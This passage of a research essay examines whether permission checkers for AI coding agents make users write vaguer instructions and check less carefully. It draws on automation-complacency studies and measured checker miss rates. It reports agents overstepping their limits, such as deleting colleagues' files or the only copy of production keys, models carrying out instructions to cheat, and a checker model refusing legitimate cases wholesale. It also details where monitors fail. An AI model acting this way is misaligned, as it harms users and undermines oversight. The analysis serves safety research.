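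Laboratory research on automation suggests that a safeguard could affect risk-taking in two opposite ways. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three experiments in which people took fewer risks when a machine did more of the task, apparently because they felt less in control of the outcome. But they took more risks when the machine was more reliable. A permission checker takes decisions away from users and may also make the system seem more reliable, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger. The effect of reliability does fit the idea that people take more risks when they believe a safeguard will catch more of their dangerous requests.

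### Actions on which users hold back

Users relax more about some tasks than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales. For the email, they trusted it least (3.10) and most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the answer.

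The researchers attribute the students' caution to the combination of being unable to take the email back and knowing someone else would see it. Students also objected when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even if they considered the result a success. The study had only five tasks, which differed in many ways, so it is hard to be sure which feature mattered. The students gave their ratings after the agent had acted, so the ratings show that they wanted to be asked first, but not whether they had worded the instruction carefully.

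Programmers set similar limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control of their computer. One interviewee asks the agent why a deletion is needed and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally.

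This caution about irreversible actions helps only if people recognise when they are asking for one. Someone who tells an AI to email a professor knows that an email will be sent. But "clean up old branches" doesn't mention deletion or the shared server, so a user who would refuse a request to delete a colleague's work may not realise that the instruction permits it.

An experiment that recorded behaviour found less caution than these opinions suggest. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students completed 16 tasks in a system for managing posts and user accounts, and 50 of them could use an AI assistant. Those students sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion, about as many as for looking something up, and 0.25 for each update. The researchers had expected students to rely on it less for destructive operations, but the differences between kinds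 of operation were not statistically significant. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant.

Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, partly because counting messages doesn't show whether a request was careful or casual. The students were also deleting records in a test system, so they may have felt they had nothing to lose. The large differences between people would complicate any experiment on compensation. If some people delegate nearly everything and others hardly anything, a small group could easily contain too many of one kind, so it would be better to observe the same person with and without a safeguard.

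Trust may influence delegation more than risk does. Dizon and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan, who considered how motivation, difficulty, risk and trust relate to whether people want to hand a task to AI. Trust correlated most strongly with people's preferences. Safeguards could therefore encourage delegation even if users don't weigh the danger, since a user may see a permission checker as a sign that the whole product is trustworthy. But someone can also trust an agent because it does good work and have no opinion about its safeguards, so the finding supports risk compensation only indirectly.

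### Asking an AI to cheat

Users sometimes make a request because they want the wrongful result. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. They could report the number themselves or have a machine do it, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

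People cheated most when they could get a machine to misreport die rolls without explicitly telling it to. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they gave the machine explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. About half were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from. Just 12–16% asked for honest reporting when they only set a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

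The usual explanation is moral distance. Someone who reports a six after rolling a two has lied, and so has someone who writes a rule that turns twos into sixes. But someone who turns a dial towards "profit" can avoid thinking about how the machine will make the money. The instruction feels less wrong, even though the person wants the same money and can guess what the machine will do to get it.

This cause differs from expecting a block. The participants wanted the machine to cheat, and a refusal would have cost them money. The experiments didn't vary what people believed about refusals, so they provide no evidence on whether expecting a block makes people less careful.

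They do show that an instruction can be vague for reasons other than carelessness. An employee who tells an agent to "get the tests passing, whatever it takes" may be saving time, or may prefer not to know that the agent will delete the tests that fail. A researcher who measured only vagueness would treat both the same. An experiment on risk compensation should therefore use tasks in which nobody profits from the harm. For example, a programmer could lose part of a bonus if the agent destroys a colleague's files.

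Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for large language models. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. But the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Adding a warning made the models less likely to comply, and an explicit ban on cheating in that task worked better than a general appeal to behave ethically.

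Belief in a safeguard could still affect wrongful requests if users leave the moral judgement to the AI. Someone who wants the money from an expense claim but doesn't want to commit fraud might be unsure whether the claim is fraudulent and ask an assistant to write it, expecting it to refuse if anything were seriously wrong. Researchers could test this by giving people a doubtful claim to submit and varying what they hear about how often the assistant refuses.

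## How people stop checking when a machine also checks

A careless instruction does less damage if the user reads what the agent proposes and stops it in time. Users can become worse at this even if they word their instructions as carefully as before. Psychologists first measured the problem in flight simulators, because automation had left pilots watching systems they had previously operated themselves.

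### Missed failures in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either low or high for some people and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

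After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They were able to check well, but stopped doing so when they had other work. Whether the reliability changed mattered more than how high it was. This suggests that people were settling into a habit, because someone weighing the danger would watch an unreliable routine more closely than a reliable one.

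Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss problems because a machine is helping them or would have missed them anyway. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

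Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". But the students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and lost about six on the other twelve, where they did worse than the unaided students. The loss offset about 55% of the gain. This share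 would have been smaller if the researchers had made the aid fail less often.

Overconfidence doesn't explain these errors. Students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They gave these estimates at the end and may have trusted the aid more while flying, but all had heard beforehand that it could fail. They also seem to have gained nothing from paying less attention, since they steered no better than the unaided students and found the task just as hard. This fits poorly with Peltzman's theory of a trade-off.

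In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among both experts and novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

### Silent alarms

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing while it is silent. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot complies with the warning by acting when it appears, and relies on it by no longer looking for signs of ice because there is no warning. In Skitka's experiment, students relied on the aid when they missed unannounced events, and complied with it when they followed its wrong instructions.

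An AI system that blocks dangerous actions mainly encourages users to rely on its silence. When a permission checker stops a command, the software enforces the decision, so the user rarely has to decide whether to comply. Anthropic reports that at the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. In the rest, the only information users had from it was that it hadn't blocked anything.

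People are likely to correct too much compliance sooner than too much reliance. A pilot who responds to a false ice warning can look and see that there is no ice, but a user who relies on a silent checker may go weeks without discovering a deletion it missed. Even with practice, though, people don't adjust well. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students did a visual detection task with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to the warnings' validity and kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

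### Looking without noticing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people check less well when they believe a machine has already checked. Participants searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it people examined and for how long. About half the participants worked alone. The others double-checked boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected and marked with red where it found defects. The robot actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had decided in advance which defects to mark.

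Everyone saw the same 320 pictures in four batches, with 24 defects in each. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three batches, but in the last batch five defects had no mark. People who worked alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and people who worked with the robot found 3.3.

Both groups examined about 90% of each picture and spent about the same time on it. They also reported making a similar effort and feeling responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues think that people with the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. They mention a similar finding about airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If this also happens to people who use AI agents, records of whether a user opened a list of commands, or how long it stayed on the screen, will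 overstate how well the user checked it.

The result is statistically fragile. The final sample had 42 people, and the difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which is used to detect a difference in the expected direction alone. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and people found 3.3 of the other 5, so together they would find about 98% if people accepted all the correct marks. People working alone found about 80%. Inattention reduced the robot's expected benefit by only about 5%. But people working with the robot missed 34% of the defects it had failed to mark, compared with 15% for people working alone.

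People often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. It seems to depend on having a good partner. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier researchers found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and found that people worked harder when the partner performed badly. Users may therefore be most likely to stop reading an agent's commands when the permission checker is good, which is also when their reading adds least.

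### Assisted driving

Drivers also pay less attention when a machine takes over part of the task. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, has studied this with drivers who borrowed cars for about a month. In *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), it reported that drivers on motorways were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit when they used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, or a system that also steers. They may have felt safer at a higher speed, but cruise control also makes speeding easier because a driver can choose a speed once and not think about it again.

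The Institute's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed 20 drivers. After a month with a system that both steered and kept its distance from the car ahead, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. Only about half of the 20 drivers had this system, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the change over the month suggests that drivers pay even less attention as they get used to the car steering well.

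### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger test of whether people read permission prompts. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

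The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's permission checker blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the checker disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the checker, or by neither.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
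| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human attention would be most useful for the 116 commands that the checker missed, but testers refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that the checker blocked. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that the checker missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone.

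Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, although people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have thought it couldn't do much harm in a test environment.

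Testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It did find a difference in the same direction among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who choose different modes may give their agents different work.

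Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are approving by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because someone who read every command carefully would still approve 99% if only 1% were dangerous. Comparing it with the figure for plans, which Claude sometimes presents for approval before it starts work, is more informative. Users reject 39% of plans, so the same people can evidently be critical of what an agent proposes, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

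A plan also gives the user more to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. An AI system left six, four, two or one of the six possible responses available. People with only one response, which they could accept or refuse, chose faster than the others and felt less responsible for a crash. Two available responses were enough to prevent this. A permission prompt likewise offers one action to accept or refuse, so users may feel that the agent has already made the decision. In the drone experiment, though, the one remaining response was correct in nine of the ten situations, so people were usually right to accept it quickly.

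Anthropic's experiment provides little evidence about risk compensation, because the researchers didn't tell testers that a checker was protecting them. It shows how rarely people stop a dangerous command when they are the only safeguard. Telling half the testers that a checker was also reviewing each command would show whether people become even less careful when they think they are protected.

### The cost of staying alert

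Economists explain inattention differently, arguing that checking becomes less worthwhile as the machine improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Modern AI systems fail rarely but unpredictably, and the failures can be very expensive, so employers want people to watch for them. Bastani and Cachon find that motivating people to do this can become harder and more costly as the AI becomes more reliable.

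An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an employer can't see whether a worker checks the AI's output but does find out if an error gets through, so it pays a bonus for each task without an error. Checking a task takes effort worth $1 to the worker and catches every error. If the AI makes an error in one task in ten, a worker who never checks still gets the bonus nine times out of ten, so checking is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $10. If the AI improves to one error in a hundred tasks, the bonus has to be at least $100.

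Checks also prevent fewer errors when the AI is better. With the worse AI, the employer gains from paying the bonus if each error would cost it more than $100. With the better AI, which makes a tenth as many errors, each error would have to cost more than $10,000.

Someone using an agent on their own files doesn't need a bonus to have a reason to check, because they bear the loss themselves. But they gain less from checking when a safeguard improves. A permission checker that blocks 89% of dangerous commands reduces the expected benefit of reading a command by about 89%, if the commands it misses are no worse than those it blocks. It may then be sensible to stop reading routine commands.

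When people put in less effort because the AI is better, their decisions can get worse overall. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which recruiters were randomly given better or worse AI recommendations about job candidates. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters. The drop in effort therefore offset more than 100% of the AI's improvement, though the experiment compared a better AI with a worse one, not AI with no AI.

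Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show how this can happen when people misjudge what an AI can do. In their model, a worker spends a fixed time setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends as long as they like reviewing the result and correcting mistakes. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The chance of success is

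1 − e^(−a − t)

where a measures how capable the AI is at the task and t is the time spent on review. Without any review, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a). The worker chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible, but relies on their own estimate of a.

The table applies this formula to a worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. The worker overestimates *a* by the same factor, about 2.3, in the second and fourth rows.

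| AI's success rate without review | Rate the worker believes | Hours of review per project | Projects | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 | 47 | 32 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.80 | 56 | 33 |
| 26% | 26% (correct) | 0.69 | 59 | 37 |
| 26% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 26 |

The overconfident worker completes 33 successful projects with the weaker AI but only 26 with the stronger one, which is fewer than with no AI. The stronger AI leads the worker to stop reviewing too soon. With a correct belief about the AI, the worker would complete 37. Qi and Wang prove that this reversal can happen only if people overestimate the AI enough. If people underestimate it, a better AI still improves their results, but by less than it could.

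These losses depend on beliefs staying wrong, since a worker who saw three quarters of their projects fail would presumably start reviewing again. Qi and Wang think misjudgements persist because AI systems change quickly and perform differently on different tasks. In the model, a failed project is worth nothing, but a dangerous command that gets through can also destroy finished work. People who check too little could therefore lose more than the table shows.

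### Fitting checks to the stakes

People say they check more when they have more to lose. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without looking closely. They had often done so because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said that for valuable work, they wouldn't directly use what an AI gave them. Another checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and stopped.

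Some interviewees knowingly took the risk of not checking. Others realized only afterwards that they hadn't checked, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several associated inattention with short or vague prompts. One wrote long prompts when thinking about a task and otherwise typed something like "Can you do this?" Users may therefore write vaguer prompts and stop checking at the same time, though someone who knows exactly what they want can also write a short prompt.

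The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had an error that the tests didn't detect. Participants found and fixed the undetected error in only 28 of 71 cases, although the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

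When participants missed an error, they were usually still confident, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the error, although part of that time went on fixing it. Passing the tests may have reassured people in the same way as a permission checker that doesn't block anything. But everyone had the tests, so the experiment can't show whether people would have checked more carefully without them.

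Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed half of the undetected errors that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants improved more clearly after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They then fixed 51% of undetected errors, up from 28%, though practice with the agent may have helped.

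Attention isn't enough if people can't recognise a mistake. Beginners fixed 17% of the undetected errors, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems wears away the skills people need to supervise them. One of the interviewees said their coding skills were already "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

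## How vague instructions weaken the automated check

A permission checker compares each action with what the user asked for, so it has less to compare when a careless user makes a vague request. This makes it less dependable than a seat belt, which holds reckless and careful drivers equally firmly. The earlier model of careless requests left out this effect by using a fixed catch rate. If vague wording does lower the catch rate, then when users relax, the agent proposes more dangerous actions and the checker stops a smaller share of them.

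### The same command with and without a limit

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a clean-up task. A user asks an agent to delete old files left over from experiments for a range of tickets (numbered entries in a team's list of work). The user is entitled to delete only their own files but doesn't mention this in the request.

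The agent finds files that match the range, including some that belong to a colleague, and proposes a command to delete them all. The checker receives this command together with the user's request. The user asked to delete old artifacts in that range and didn't exclude other people's, so the checker approves the command. When the researchers added a sentence limiting the task to the user's own artifacts, the checker blocked the same command.

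The command was equally dangerous both times, but the added sentence showed that the deletion went beyond what the user had authorized. Knowing who owned the files wouldn't have been enough, because people sometimes want an agent to clean up after a whole team. A user who read a permission prompt might have noticed the colleague's name and stopped the deletion, but the checker can judge what the user authorized only from what they wrote.

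Vague wording doesn't weaken the prohibitions that hold whatever the user says, such as the one on sending private data outside the organisation.

### Three checkers and 143 out-of-scope actions

Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 operations tasks. The agents had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete artifacts or branches. Each task had a reference answer that listed what the agent could change, and any action aimed at something else counted as out of scope. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions.

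The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorized ones, while Codex's blocked 7% and 10%. In all three products, the difference between the two blocking rates could be due to chance.

On requests like these, when the checker lets an action through, a user learns almost nothing about whether it is in scope. If 10% of all actions were out of scope, 8.7% of those that Claude Code's checker let through would still be out of scope, and 10.3% for Codex.

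For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands contained the rule that put the action out of scope. These rules concerned who owned an item, which piece of software it belonged to, or whether it was in a development or production environment. A careful person with the same information might have approved the actions too, so it seems harsh to blame the checkers for most of these misses, even though the colleague still loses the files.

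The researchers then added one sentence to each request naming the permitted owner, environment and, in most tasks, software. They sent the recorded actions back to the checkers without running them.

| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
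| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from those in the first runs because checkers don't always give the same answer twice. Given the same requests and actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24 actions in three separate runs. The drop to two misses with the scope stated is much larger than this variation.

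A stricter checker would normally catch more dangerous actions but also block more harmless ones. Here both kinds of error fell, which suggests the checkers had lacked information rather than caution. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found much the same when he gave 23 AI models examples of what each safety rule did and didn't cover. All 23 caught more hazards, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. Beno works for a company that sells approval software, and he used synthetic data. However, his rules were general rather than limits on a particular task, so the benefit of explicit rules doesn't seem confined to the tasks Yang and colleagues used.

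### Why a better model isn't enough

Yang and colleagues also replaced each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company. Misses rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 out of 84, and for Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 out of 35. They fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code, but this was misleading because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer every time a case reached the checker's reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

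The researchers then compared nine models using the same checking procedure. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from in-scope ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the in-scope ones.

Giving the checker more information about the files and jobs didn't reduce misses overall either. Across the models, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% when the checker could also read the output of earlier commands, and 59% when it could see each item's current owner and status as well. These details can show that a file belongs to a colleague, but not that the user wanted the colleague's files left alone.

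The same details became useful once the request stated the scope. A sentence stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9% on its own, and adding command output cut them to 2%. The output mattered most for cancelling jobs, where a command may contain only an identification number. Even with the scope stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without output showing whose job the number referred to, compared with 4% with it.

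Claude Code and Qwen Code don't show their checkers this output, which makes some of the user's limits harder to enforce.

A checker may also identify an action as unauthorized and still approve it. Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk, nearly always with a comment that the effect was small, contained or reversible.

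### How agents respond to vague requests

Stating the scope affected the agents even more than the checkers. All three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs had ended with out-of-scope changes.

A vague request makes the agent and the checker poor backups for each other, because both work from it. If it doesn't specify whose files to delete, the same gap can mislead both, so their failures are not independent. If they were, and each failed one time in ten, both would fail together only one time in a hundred.

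Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents make wrong changes as requests become vaguer. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks and ran several agents without any approval step. When the request named its target exactly, the agents changed something they shouldn't have in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it identified the target only by a phrase like "the old one", the rate was 75.1%. The agents acted somewhat less often on the vague requests, but wrong-target changes were still about 6.6 times as common across all runs.

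Vagueness about the target was more harmful than vagueness about the action. "Clean up old branches" is vague in the more harmful way, since it's fairly clear that some branches should be deleted but not which ones. At the vaguest level of intent, agents changed the wrong thing in 50.4% of the runs in which they acted, up from 31.9%. Saying the task was in a shared or production environment barely changed how often agents acted. These experiments used fairly small models, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

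An agent can clarify a vague instruction by asking which item the user meant before the checker has to judge anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4, in another product, asked in 1.7%. However, Claude Code's auto mode discourages such questions.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested the effect of stated limits, using a separate set of everyday tasks. Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that passage. Asked to tidy a folder, for example, it deleted the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys.

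Qu and colleagues suspect that agents match their actions to the text of a stated limit instead of working out what the user would want. If so, a complete limit would work very well, but an incomplete one could leave the user exposed to anything it omitted. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the reference answers, so each sentence contained every limit the task needed. Someone writing in a hurry may exclude production but forget a colleague's files, and the study didn't test such partial limits.

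Users can also lose a limit after stating it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checker rereads the conversation each time it looks for such limits. If the software has shortened a long conversation and dropped the message containing the limit, the checker can no longer find it.

### Why miss rates vary so much

Companies have reported much lower miss rates than Yang and colleagues found. Anthropic's first published figure for auto mode was 17%, based on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily have been 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, it might treat a request to tidy a pull request ("Clean up the PR") as permission for a force-push.

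Shortly afterwards, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, the set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks that Yang and colleagues later used. In Claude Code, 81.0% of the unsafe actions went ahead. Some were edits inside the project folder, which the checker doesn't review, but it also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji, Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the 17%, because their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side.

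OpenAI's figures for Codex show a similar contrast. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex checker caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. Anthropic also had an outside company, Apollo Research, test its own checker with synthetic attacks, and improved it in response.

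| Checker | What it had to judge | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | 10% |
| Claude Code | Clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests, November study | 54% |
| Qwen Code | The same tasks | 80% |
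| Claude Code | Unsafe actions after ambiguous requests, April study | 81% |
| Codex | The same tasks, November study | 93% |

The versions differ, so the table doesn't show which product is safest. The variation within each product is more informative. The same checker can miss about one dangerous action in ten when the danger is visible in the command, and more than half when the danger depends on a limit the user left out. These figures aren't miss rates for ordinary use, which depend on how often people write requests as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench.

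### How much carelessness would cancel the benefit

The tester experiment gives a rough estimate of how much risk compensation would cancel out the checker's benefit. Testers let through 910 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, about 7.8 times as many as the 116 the checker let through. If people came to rely on the checker so much that agents proposed 7.8 times as many commands like these, as many would get through as when testers did the reviewing.

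The margin is much smaller for someone who reviews commands well. A person who caught 80% of the dangerous commands would have let through about 211, so such commands would only have to become 1.8 times as common to erase the margin. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged that the checker was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

Both figures assume that the checker still catches 89% of dangerous commands. This is reasonable if careless users only cause more commands that look dangerous regardless of the request. But vague requests lead to actions such as deleting a colleague's file, which can look just like deleting the user's own, and the checker misses many more of these.

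Suppose careful instructions would lead to 100 clearly dangerous commands. Testers would let through about 86 and the checker about 11, so the checker would prevent about 75 accidents. Now suppose users become vaguer, and agents also propose some out-of-scope actions, of which the checker misses 54%. About 139 such actions would cause another 75 accidents and cancel the benefit. The total would then be 239 dangerous actions, about 2.4 times the original 100.

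The table shows how many times as common dangerous actions would have to become under different assumptions about the extra ones.

| Reviewer whom the checker replaces | Checker misses 11% of the extra actions | Misses 54% | Misses 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tester (catches 14%) | 7.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Careful reviewer (catches 80%) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

This estimate is rough because it treats all accidents as equally bad and combines results from different experiments and tools (the 93% comes from Codex and the 11% from Claude Code). But the estimate suggests that for vague requests, the checker's margin over an inattentive person is much smaller than 7.8, and that a careful reviewer could lose the whole benefit by becoming only slightly vaguer.

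Nobody has measured how much vaguer people become when a checker protects them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues found a sixfold rise in wrong-target changes, so a 2.4-fold increase is possible, at least for someone who used to name every target exactly and then stopped. Many users were probably never that precise, so they have less precision to lose.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Records of real use can show the net effect more directly, because they include any change in how users behave in response to the checker. In the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found that auto mode also had the lower rate at every severity level it tested. If the sessions were otherwise similar, this would suggest that the checker prevented more harm than any extra carelessness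 caused.

But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for work on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. That would raise the figure for manual approval even if the checker did nothing. On the other hand, less careful users may have chosen auto mode, which would make the checker look worse than it is.

Anthropic also counted only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The percentages therefore depend on how often those systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would both mean serious harm in about six of every 10,000 sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

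The comparison also leaves out harm that users explicitly requested. This makes sense for judging whether an agent overreached, but it could hide some risk compensation. Someone who feels protected may knowingly ask for something reckless, such as deleting every branch older than a month. If the agent does exactly that, the loss wouldn't count towards either percentage.

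## Safeguard designs that keep users careful

Designers can try to get users to give clearer instructions or check more closely. They can also accept that users will be careless and limit the damage. Most tests of these designs measured how many harmful actions got through over a short period, so they don't show whether users become less careful once they know the design well.

### Asking for the missing limit

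A request like "Clean up old branches" becomes much safer if the agent first asks whose branches the user means, and the answer should also help the agent do the job correctly. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to their requests, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex.

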